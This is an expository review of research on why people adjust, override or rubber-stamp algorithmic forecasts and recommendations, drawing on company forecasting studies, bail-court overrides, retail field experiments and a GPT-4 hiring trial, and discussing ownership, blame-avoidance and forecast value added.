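# Why Staff Change Algorithmic Outputs for Reasons Other Than Accuracy

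## What it means to change an algorithm's output, and when it is justified

People who receive a forecast, score or recommendation from an algorithm often change it before anyone acts on it, and accuracy is only one of their reasons. At the British subsidiary of an American drug company, for example, managers met every month to review computer-made forecasts of demand and decide whether to raise or lower them. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) recorded one such meeting, about a medicine for people. The group concentrated on the last three months of sales and looked for a cause behind every rise and fall. When they discussed why October had been low and November high, the first explanation was "We always do better in November," which was then questioned with "we didn't last year, did we?"

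The managers in that room knew their market, and the meeting was officially meant to add that knowledge to the forecast. They also had colleagues watching them, and a marketing manager found it hard to admit that a swing in sales had no known cause.

Similar situations arise wherever an organization gives a person an algorithmic output, meaning a forecast, score, ranking, recommendation or draft produced by a statistical model or AI system. Banks do this with credit ratings and courts with risk assessments of defendants. A reviewer is the person assigned to check the output, who may change it. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop what an AI system does. How often reviewers change outputs varies widely. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined over 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Staff at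 a food manufacturer changed 91% of their forecasts. Staff at a retailer changed about 8%, but four people there had more than 26,000 forecasts to review each week.

### Four ways to change an output

The simplest change is an adjustment, which alters the size of a number. For example, the software forecasts sales of 600 units and the manager enters 650. An override replaces a recommendation with a different decision, as when an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge orders detention. In both cases the organization can keep both versions and see later which was closer. Forecast value added uses that comparison to measure the share of the algorithm's error that human changes remove, and it is negative when they add error.

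Reviewers can also change an output indirectly, by altering the inputs or settings until the result looks right. The drug company's software drew a trend line through past sales, and its users could choose how much history to include. They usually included two years, but sometimes as little as six months. They tried different lengths until the line seemed plausible, and if it still looked wrong, they dragged it with the mouse. One forecaster described the goal as "a more reasonable forecast".

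Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found a less innocent version in almost a quarter of a million loan applications. The rating used only hard information, meaning facts that can be entered in a form, and the loan officers had no formal discretion over it. But their pay depended on the volume of loans, and they entered the inputs again and again to get applications over the cut-off. Repetition alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since people also re-enter figures to correct typing errors. But an earlier version of the study showed that additional trials predicted default, which honest corrections would hardly explain.

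Changing an algorithm's inputs is sometimes justified. The drug company's logistics managers cleaned the sales history before forecasting, because sales in a month when the product ran out understate demand. But this kind of change is hard to see afterwards, since the software did produce the final number.

Suppression goes further and hides the output. In its full form, a manager makes sure nobody else sees an unwelcome result. The drug company is only a milder case. Its staff kept no record of the automatic forecasts they replaced, so Fildes and Goodwin had to approximate them with other software. Managers still called the final figures "System forecasts".

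### Outside information and the broken leg

The standard good reason for changing an output is that the reviewer has outside information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm's data do not contain. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now reject the equation's prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the cases used to build it.

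The example is persuasive because the doctor's fact is certain, clearly missing from the equation and close to decisive. Most of the information reviewers bring to a meeting is less certain, less clearly missing or less decisive. A sales manager may know that a promotion starts next month, which past sales cannot show, but still have to guess how many units it will add. Whether a fact is missing also depends on the model. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*, asked 120 forecasters which events were important to their use of judgment. About half named promotions and advertising, and 36% named holidays. But a statistical model can include holidays, and a reviewer who raises the forecast for a holiday already in the model counts it twice.

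There is little evidence that reviewers make good use of outside information. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, and forecasters seemed to respond more to irrelevant cues than to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a similar pattern among judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events, though the researchers call this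 evidence suggestive.

The size of an adjustment is a rough clue to whether it is justified. In the non-retail companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed, large adjustments tended to improve forecasts and small ones achieved little. Their explanation is that managers want a solid reason before making a large change, because they will have to answer for it if they are wrong.

Staff can also have legitimate aims other than accuracy. When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average percentage error rose from 32% to 65%, which at first made their changes look like bad forecasting. But they were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shelves would rarely be empty. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 as a safety margin. The 550 would be a stock target, which is a decision based on the forecast rather than an estimate of sales. This purpose was defensible,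 but staff called both numbers "forecasts", so a colleague in another department could easily have mistaken 550 for expected sales.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment in which Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff at a US car-parts chain adjust the forecasts that feed its inventory algorithm. Profits rose by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. One would expect a statistical model to be weakest for products with little sales history.

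### Mistakes, distrust and organizational motives

A reviewer who has neither outside information nor a different legitimate aim may change an output because of an honest mistake of judgment. People see patterns in noise, and they can explain nearly anything after the fact. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from December 2003, when Saddam Hussein was captured. The price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and the same news channel used the capture to explain both movements. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a conference talk (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), adds that a large error in the previous forecast also prompts changes, whether or not that error helps predict next month.

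Overly optimistic changes do more damage than needless tinkering. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the manager raises this to 650, and sales come to 580. The change has increased the error from 20 units to 70. More than a third of the upward changes at the three non-retail companies went in the wrong direction in this way. Downward changes did much better, presumably because they were less likely to come from optimism.

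People may also change a forecast because they distrust algorithms as such, and experiments can isolate this motive. Önkal and colleagues (2009), whose work Fildes and Goodwin discuss, gave people identical forecasts and varied only the supposed source. Participants made larger changes when they believed the forecast came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert, a difference that no pattern in the data can explain. One proposed reason is that people expect perfection from a machine and lose faith in it after a visible error that they would forgive in a person.

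Organizational motives come from the reviewer's position. They require an audience, or at least a reward or penalty that depends on something other than accuracy, whereas mistakes and distrust would affect even someone working alone. A statistics course may therefore cure a reviewer's habit of seeing patterns in noise, but it will not stop a manager who understands the statistics and changes the output to protect a budget.

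Four such motives recur in the research. Reviewers may want a result that feels like their own work and that they are prepared to stand behind. They may want to show that their job still needs a person, and Fildes and Goodwin compare some very small tweaks to leaving a "calling card". They may want to avoid blame by choosing whatever they can most easily defend if things go wrong. They may also have political reasons, changing a number to suit a department or a public message. For example, a sales team may keep the forecast low to collect a reward for exceeding it.

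A performative intervention is a change made mainly to affect how the person or organization looks, whatever it does to accuracy. The calling card is the purest example. Ownership fits the label less well, because a person can want a number to be their own even when nobody else is looking.

### Why the same motive can produce changes or rubber-stamping

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, and automation bias means giving it more. Whether a reviewer shows either one therefore depends on how good the algorithm is. Ignoring a bad algorithm is not aversion, and a reviewer who follows an excellent one nearly every time may have judged it correctly.

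People show automation bias when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or when they act on its wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In their experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and a comparison group of 702 members of the public in nine countries had to identify a military target. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants who accepted wrong advice from the algorithm showed signs of automation bias, and those who refused its correct advice showed signs of aversion. The cadets were less prone to such errors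 than the public, possibly because of their training, though the researchers say they cannot prove this.

One simple habit can cause both errors in the same person. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), also in the collection that *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* covers, found that people tend to blend their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions:

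final number = *w* × algorithm's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

The weight *w* stays about the same whether or not the person has valuable private information. If the algorithm's estimate is 600, the manager's is 700, and *w* is one half, the manager enters 650. The manager has then relied too much on the algorithm if the extra 100 units are a confirmed order that the software has no record of, and too little if they are a hunch.

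Organizational motives are less predictable, because whether they lead staff to accept or change outputs depends on what the organization notices. Suppose the reviewers in two offices all want to avoid blame. In one, the head responds to every bad outcome by asking why the reviewer ignored the software. In the other, the head asks why anyone pays a reviewer who only clicks "approve". Reviewers in the first office will drift towards approving outputs without examining them, while those in the second will make needless changes. An observer who looked only at behavior might diagnose automation bias in the first office and algorithm aversion in the second, even though both groups could hold the same opinion of the software.

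Some evidence for the first kind of office comes from American bail courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a mistake harms the judge less when there is a recommendation to point to, although the result does not show what any judge was thinking. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. It is more plausible that detention was the safer choice while voters were paying attention than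 that the judges briefly changed their view of the algorithm.

Workload and lack of authority both lead to oversight in name only. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on AI systems, uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like human control but no longer provide it. It gives the example of a reviewer who is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise or evidence to disagree. Such a reviewer may have no motive beyond getting through the day's cases.

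### Mixed motives and lucky changes

Changes rarely have a single cause. The drug company's forecasters believed that sales of a medicine rise, level off and then fall when the patent expires, but their software could only draw straight lines. The limitation was real, but Fildes and Goodwin argue that it was also a convenient pretext, because it let product managers show colleagues their expertise and push forecasts in directions that suited them. A manager could believe the correction was right, enjoy making it and benefit from it. Asking a manager for the one real reason may therefore not get a useful answer, even if the manager tries to be candid.

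A change made for a bad reason can still make a forecast more accurate. In their survey paper, Fildes and Goodwin cite earlier research by Galbraith and Merrill (1996), who asked forecasters about changes made for political reasons. Over 60% reported that such changes made forecasts less accurate, but 15% reported an improvement. Suppose the software forecasts 650 units, and a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast persuades colleagues to lower it to 600. If sales come to 580, the change has reduced the error from 70 units to 20.

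## How to tell whether a change was made for accuracy

One lucky or unlucky month proves little about a reviewer. Companies that keep both versions of a forecast can average the errors over many months and products, and then calculate forecast value added:

forecast value added = 1 − (average error after changes ÷ average error of the algorithm)

The manager who raised a forecast from 600 units to 650 was off by 70 units when sales came to 580, while the software was off by 20. Forecast value added is therefore 1 − 70/20 = −2.5, or −250%. If the manager had lowered the forecast to 590, the error would have been 10 units and the result +50%. The highest possible figure is 100%, for changes that remove the error entirely, but there is no lower limit. If the software had missed by one unit, the manager's error of 70 would have produced −6,900%. Averaging the manager's errors and the software's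 errors before dividing them keeps one such case from dominating the overall result.

Changes that make forecasts less accurate may still have been meant to improve them, because an honest forecaster can be bad at the job. But someone who makes hundreds of changes based on real outside information should improve at least some kinds of forecast, and researchers have looked for such improvements in company records.

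### Forecasts at four companies

Fildes and Goodwin studied four British companies: the drug company, the food manufacturer, the retailer and a maker of cleaning products. The researchers collected the software's forecasts, the final forecasts and the actual sales. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings. The drug company alone held 17 of these meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

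Fildes and Goodwin report that staff changed 75% of forecasts on average, which can only describe the manufacturers. According to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), staff changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers, and 8% or 14% at the retailer, depending on the product group. Most of the data came from the retailer, so staff changed only 19% of all 66,068 forecasts.

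At the manufacturers, the changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points, from about 37% to 34%. That is a forecast value added of roughly 10%, which is modest given how many meetings the changes took. Raising a forecast also had a very different effect on accuracy from lowering it, which the average doesn't show. The last column below gives the forecast value added, calculated from the errors in the 2006 paper. The median is the middle error when all the errors are sorted by size, so a few very large ones barely affect it.

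| Changes at the three manufacturers | Software's error | Error after changes | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, mean | 29.1% | 39.6% | −36% |
| Upward, median | 20.2% | 17.6% | +13% |
| Downward, mean | 46.9% | 26.6% | +43% |
| Downward, median | 20.7% | 15.7% | +24% |

Lowering a forecast helped on both the mean and the median. Raising one appears harmful on the mean but mildly useful on the median, because a few very bad increases outweighed many modest improvements in the mean. Anyone who quotes a single figure for forecast value added should therefore say whether it is a mean or a median.

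Fildes and Goodwin blame the bad increases on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing tend to encourage. They also considered whether staff had foreseen a real rise in sales but got the month wrong. If so, the next month's change should usually have been right. But at the manufacturers, 33% of the changes that followed a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction, and for increases it was 43%. Optimism is a reasonable guess, but a manager who wanted a high forecast for other reasons would make the same errors.

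The size of a change is also informative. Fildes and colleagues split the changes into a smaller and a larger half and counted how often each went in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, the larger ones were in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller ones 55%, barely better than chance. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%.

Very small changes reminded Fildes and Goodwin of a "calling card", but they also suggest a more innocent explanation, that a forecaster with unreliable news about a coming event may be hedging. The data do not show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against dismissing all small changes as being for show. When the researchers cancelled the smaller half of the changes in a sample they had set aside for testing, accuracy did not generally improve. For decreases at the manufacturers, the average error rose from 29.8%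 to 36.0%, because many of the small decreases had been cautious changes in the right direction.

A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early than of those that come up late. After a while, the consultant said, they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, so they accept the rest with little scrutiny. If that is right, some of the early changes are made more to justify the meeting than to improve the forecast. But this is an anecdote, and there might be another explanation, which is that a sensible chair puts the most important products first because they deserve the closest attention. A company could test this by randomizing the order of the products and checking whether the early forecasts are still changed more often.

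### The retailer's puzzling errors

The retailer's increases had a forecast value added of about −100%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. The smaller increases went in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the staff were incompetent or were inflating the numbers for some private purpose.

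But they were often setting stock levels, which can't be judged with the formula. If the retailer stocks 550 units and sells 500, the formula gives an error of 50 units, even though every customer found the product on the shelf. Judging a stock level means weighing the sales lost to empty shelves against the cost of holding surplus goods. The retailer had never done this. It had not decided how often it could accept running out, and nobody had checked whether the changes led to too much stock or too little. So the discovery showed that the staff were not making absurd forecasts, but it did not show that their stock levels were good.

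Fildes and colleagues say only that the confusion probably accounts for much of the bias, so it may not explain everything. When the retailer's staff lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%, as one would expect if they were trying to predict sales. They seem to have used the same number both to correct for promotions and to add a safety margin.

The retailer's data also show that a reviewer can get a good forecast value added just because the software is poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the staff's final figures. Even where staff helped by lowering the forecast, the average error was 28.5%, compared with 24.5% for the previous week's sales.

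The earlier evidence came from only four companies, and later researchers used different measures. Fildes and colleagues pooled six studies and applied the same calculations to all the data. Increases were again more likely to make a forecast worse, while decreases typically helped, particularly large ones. The results still varied between datasets.

They also found that statistically correcting for bias after people had made their changes improved the forecasts. Part of the human error must therefore have been regular enough for a formula to remove. Either optimism or a bonus scheme that rewards high forecasts could produce that regularity.

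### Decisions and the missing outcome

Sales forecasts are convenient to study because researchers can see the actual sales whichever number the manager chose. But many other decisions prevent researchers from seeing the outcome they need to judge them. For example, if a defendant is kept in jail, researchers can't observe whether release would have been safe.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 who go free, 16 miss a court date or are arrested again. The court's records can't show how many of the 20 detainees would have done the same. The judge's overrides were all correct if every one of them would have, but if none would have, the judge jailed 20 people unnecessarily.

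Angelova and colleagues faced this problem with 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. When the researchers made the best and then the worst possible assumption about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to be useful.

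A lenient judge releases more people and will probably see more misconduct, even if the judge is very good at telling who is risky. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

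Some of those people had been in jail, so the researchers still had to estimate how many would have committed misconduct if released. They used the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 16% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 80%, and 18% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 20% if everyone below that score went free, as they would under the algorithm. The researchers repeated this for many scores to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

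The overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, with no change in how many people the judges released. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend on extending the line correctly. That seems fairly safe here, since many judges already released most of these defendants and other ways of drawing the line gave similar results. The method can show that about a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm, but most estimates for single judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably decide which ones to trust.

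Bail is an unusually good setting for this research because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offense. An override that increases misconduct at the same release rate fails by that standard, whatever the judge intended. The researchers checked whether judges were concentrating on one kind of misconduct, such as violent crime, or treating some groups of defendants differently, and found similar results. But they had no measure of judges' motives, and a judge who overrode the algorithm to look skilled could have produced the same figures.

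Comparing the less accurate judges with the more accurate ones gives some clues. The less accurate judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case holds almost no information about the next defendant, but a judge could overreact to it either by honestly misjudging the risk or by worrying about news coverage. In a survey, the less accurate judges also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

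### Letting chance decide who has the last word

An experiment can supply the missing outcomes. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car-parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from its stores. The company's merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule the software and keep the products. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. It could then compare what the same product earned under each decision.

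The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This pattern is consistent with merchants having outside information about newer products, and also with a reluctance to drop old ones, but the profit figures cannot confirm either explanation.

The later experiment found a gain of 4.92%, which seems to contradict the earlier result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let 24 merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then made the final decision. In the earlier experiment, merchants overruled the final decision itself. People may do more good by supplying a missing fact than by replacing the algorithm's conclusion, but the two experiments differ in other ways, and neither tested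 this.

The later study also includes a useful piece of mathematics for telling outside information from a general habit of aiming high or low. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's change η, so that the final error is ε + η. Its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But their changes also add scatter of their own, var(η), so they reduce the overall scatter only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). A merchant with real but weak information can therefore make the forecasts worse.

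The merchants passed this test. Their changes added a variance of about 2,361, but the covariance was about −2,065 and counts twice, so the total variance fell by roughly 1,770. The average change was only 0.32, so the merchants were not simply raising or lowering everything. They were correcting particular products in the right direction, as people with outside information would.

Not every change was worthwhile. The 20% of products with the highest total margins accounted for 97% of the gain in profit, and changes to forecasts for some low-margin products reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed 79% of the forecasts for low-margin products, almost the same share as for high-margin ones (82%). They may have found it hard to tell where they could help, or felt they had to change any forecast they reviewed.

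Kesavan and colleagues also warn that a more accurate forecast need not mean more profit. Products from large suppliers had some of the bigger gains in profit, although their forecasts did not clearly become more accurate. The retailer with the strange stock levels was an earlier example of the same problem.

### Hiring teachers with GPT-4

Hiring also has a missing-outcome problem, since applicants who are never interviewed have no interview results. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes a trial with a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, evaluators grade each answer from 1 to 5, and anyone with at least 18 points gets an interview.

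In the 2023 recruitment round, the researchers randomly divided 697 applications among three procedures. Evaluators graded the first group alone, and an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, graded the second alone. For the third, evaluators entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one. The interviewers did not know which procedure an applicant had gone through.

The organization hired 14.9% of the applicants whom people had graded alone. When GPT-4 decided alone, the rate was 10.9 percentage points higher, an increase of 73%. Using GPT-4 as an assistant slowed the grading down and made no clear difference to the hiring rate, because evaluators who had disagreed with GPT-4 at first still gave a different final grade 80.6% of the time. They overrode 87% of the GPT-4 grades that were higher than their own, but only 45% of those that were lower.

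GPT-4 gave generous scores and sent more applicants to interview, which alone would lead to more hires. But among roughly the top 50 applicants under each procedure, those ranked by GPT-4 were still 55% more likely to receive an offer than those ranked by people. The trial measured success at interview, and the best interviewees are not necessarily the best teachers.

The evaluators are unlikely to have had firm grounds for so many overrides, since two of them grading the same answer independently agreed only 44% of the time. The procedure may also have made the evaluators more stubborn, because they had already chosen a grade before they saw GPT-4's.

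Evaluators overrode GPT-4 about 16% more often on essays written with a language model, and about 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. The grading rules did not mention AI writing. Awuah and colleagues suggest that evaluators took it as a sign of laziness or dishonesty, and lost trust in GPT-4 when they saw that it did not mark these essays down. The hiring figures cannot settle whether these overrides were legitimate, because that depends on what the organization wants. If it cares about honesty, the evaluators were pursuing a legitimate aim that the rules had left out, but if it wants only its written criteria applied, they were breaking its rules.

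### Looking for reasons

Staff's motives are sometimes easier to infer when a fault makes the algorithm's output wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the workers have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. For a time, a software fault fed zeros into some of the calculations, so workers saw the wrong score for some families.

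The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information to go on, because they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records. People who override an algorithm for show would have no obvious reason to do it more often when it had failed. Fogliato and colleagues did find a slight automation bias in cases where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. But the overall pattern is better evidence of an accuracy motive than a good average result would be.

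Few organizations have a fault like that to learn from, and their own records rarely help. At three of the four British companies, staff could explain their changes in the software's notes function, but they used it so haphazardly that their notes did not enable them to explain past changes to the researchers. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said that their companies recorded the reasons for changes. That figure is hard to believe, because none of the four companies the researchers visited did so effectively.

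Asking people directly has limits too. All the company forecasters whom Fildes and colleagues interviewed said that accuracy was an objective, and they may well have been sincere. Yet the drug company preferred to forecast too high, and the retailer's staff confused forecasts with stock levels. Narrower questions, such as what the number is for or what information the reviewer had that the software lacked, may get more useful answers. Sitting in on meetings also helps, because an observer can hear how staff arrive at an explanation and see who is present, although managers may behave better when a researcher is watching.

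Researchers can also compare the same people's decisions before and after their audience changes. Angelova and colleagues could detect the pre-election shift among bail judges because elections come on fixed dates. From the court files alone, they would have learned only that judges agreed with the algorithm more in some months than in others.

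## Making the output one's own

In *A Popular and Important Tool for Forecast Users*, Gönül (2013) explains that specialists usually gather the data and run the models, and managers use the results to make decisions. This saves the managers time, but a number from another department can feel "distant, cold and alien" to them. When they change it, even slightly, they put something of themselves into it and come to regard it as theirs, a feeling researchers call ownership.

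Ownership also has a practical side, because managers must defend the numbers they act on. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, and a product manager asks the factory to make that many. If the factory's staff ask why, the product manager can only reply that the software produced the figure. But a product manager who has raised it to 650 because a large customer is opening new shops can give that reason. Fildes and Goodwin connect this with research by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), who suggested that people trust their own beliefs over someone else's advice because they have better access to the reasons behind their own beliefs. The drug company's software gave no reasons for its forecasts.

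The product manager in this example has outside information, so the change may well improve the forecast. Ownership is a separate motive because a manager with nothing to add could still want to make the number their own. Changing it to 610 would serve that purpose about as well as changing it to 650.

### What forecast users say

In *Judgmental Adjustment*, Önkal and Gönül (2005) interviewed forecasting practitioners and found that both suppliers and users of forecasts seem to see changes as a sign of caring about the forecast. According to Gönül's review, the interviewees gave several reasons for changing forecasts that concern accuracy, such as rare events, inside information and biases in the original forecast. They also wanted to feel responsible for the forecasting process and in control of it.

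The same people said they leave a forecast alone when they understand the method, when the supplier has explained the reasoning, when alternative scenarios come with the forecast, or when they trust the source. Some also work for companies that forbid changes. Most of these conditions would help a manager defend an unchanged number, which suggests that a good explanation can partly replace ownership.

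Gönül, Önkal and Goodwin (2009) surveyed 124 forecast users in Turkey for *Expectations, use and judgmental adjustment of external financial and economic forecasts*, because interviews cannot show how common a motive is. Gönül's doctoral thesis, *User Perspective in Judgmental Adjustments* (2007), gives the questions and detailed results. Almost half the respondents owned or part-owned their company, 17% were chief executives or board members, and 28% were managers. Most used exchange rate forecasts. The researchers found respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so they may not be typical of Turkish companies, let alone companies elsewhere.

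About 77% of the respondents changed the forecasts they received at least occasionally. The questionnaire offered nine reasons for changing a forecast and eight for leaving it alone, and asked people to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. The results are therefore average ratings, not percentages of people who chose each reason. Seven of the reasons come in opposite pairs:

| Subject of the reason | Importance for changing the forecast | Importance for leaving it alone |
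|---|---|---|
| Explanations (unpersuasive or persuasive) | 5.76 | 5.77 |
| Methods and analysis (unpersuasive or persuasive) | 5.55 | 5.81 |
| Presentation and language (unpersuasive or persuasive) | 5.46 | 5.69 |
| Responsibility (wanting or not wanting it) | 5.33 | 3.97 |
| Own knowledge (having or lacking it) | 5.15 | 4.48 |
| Source (biased or unbiased) | 5.03 | 5.69 |
| Source (barely known or well known) | 4.29 | 5.49 |

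The row on responsibility is the most direct evidence for ownership. Respondents thought taking responsibility was a much better reason for changing a forecast than avoiding responsibility was for leaving it alone. Taking control and responsibility was also one of the four most frequent reasons for a change, along with adding one's own knowledge, allowing for unexpected events and correcting extreme forecasts, each with an average frequency rating of 4.7 or 4.8. But people may have rated responsibility highly because wanting it sounds better than avoiding it.

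Ratings of responsibility differed by rank, at 6.10 for chief executives and board members, 5.38 for owners, 5.18 for managers and 3.90 for other staff. This pattern is consistent with people wanting ownership most when they have to answer for the decision, although the last group had only ten members. Years of experience with forecasts made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

About 87% of respondents thought that their changes improved accuracy at least occasionally, and nearly as many thought that changes made a forecast more persuasive. Yet 65% got no feedback on how accurate the forecasts had been. Those who changed forecasts often were more likely to get feedback than those who rarely did (49% against 24%), so a lack of feedback does not by itself explain frequent changes. Still, about half of those who changed forecasts often had no feedback that could have corrected their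 opinion of the changes.

### Experiments on taking part

If people change forecasts to make them their own, they should change fewer of the forecasts they helped to produce. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes an experiment by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) that tested this. One group of participants chose the forecasting technique and its settings from a range of options, while the software made those choices for the other group. The first group later changed 16% of the forecasts, and the second changed 37%.

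Ownership could explain this large difference, but people who had picked the technique may also have had less to correct because they had already built their views into the forecast.

Önkal and colleagues avoided that problem in their own experiment by giving everyone the same forecasts. They showed 86 business students 18 series of share prices, each with a forecast for the following week. They told one group that advanced software had produced the forecasts and nobody had adjusted them, and the other that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them. The forecasts included a range in which the price would probably fall, and students changed this range less when they believed an expert had already adjusted it.

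None of the students had contributed to the forecasts, so they can't have felt that the forecasts were their own. The label may have worked because people trust an expert, or because they are more comfortable with a number that someone has already checked. In a field study cited in the same paper, Lawrence and Low (1993) similarly found that users of a company information system were more willing to accept it if a colleague had been consulted about it, even if they themselves had not been. An organization may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of ownership without having every user change every number.

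In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave participants an incentive to forecast well and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result.

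People did better by modifying an algorithm, even though changes often do harm, because without permission to make changes many of them would have used their own forecasts instead. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts miss by 20 units on average and a participant's own miss by 40. If the participant may move each of the algorithm's forecasts by no more than 5 units, then even if every change is in the wrong direction, the average error cannot exceed 25, which is still well below 40.

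The appeal of slight changes is hard to explain by a concern for accuracy alone. Permission to move a forecast by a few units would be of little use to people who were sure they could beat the algorithm, but it would satisfy people who mainly wanted some say in the result. Participants in the experiments had no bosses or colleagues to impress, so the wish for a say does not seem to depend on an audience.

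Overconfidence also has to be considered. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), which Önkal and colleagues discuss, graduate students played a marketing manager and earned money for accurate forecasts. The screen showed their earnings and what they would have earned by accepting every statistical forecast. The students still changed a large share of the forecasts, lost money by doing so, and continued. In a second version, the researchers made the statistical forecast artificially accurate by averaging it with the actual result. The students changed fewer forecasts, but their final figures were still less accurate than the ones they had been given. They may have wanted to feel that the forecasts were theirs, or they may have believed each time that their next change would improve the forecast. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

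### How the drug company made its forecasts

Experiments last an hour or so, whereas Fildes and Goodwin's account of the drug company covers about fifteen years. They first studied it in 2004, as part of their work on four companies, and went back 14 years later.

Until the late 1990s, the company's staff made their own forecasts, often by laying a ruler across a printed sales graph. A group of middle managers then chose a forecasting system by nine votes to one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to use, and the sales and marketing staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

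By 2004, three logistics managers and a student on a work placement were using the system to forecast sales of about 350 products two months ahead. Fifteen product managers, each responsible for a group of products, also took part. None of the logistics managers had training in statistical forecasting, and somebody had lost the software's manual long before. One forecaster said, "I don't know how it calculates".

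The process was supposed to have two steps. Logistics managers would first produce a baseline forecast from past sales alone. A review meeting would then adjust the baseline for what the company called market intelligence, meaning news about customers, competitors and upcoming events.

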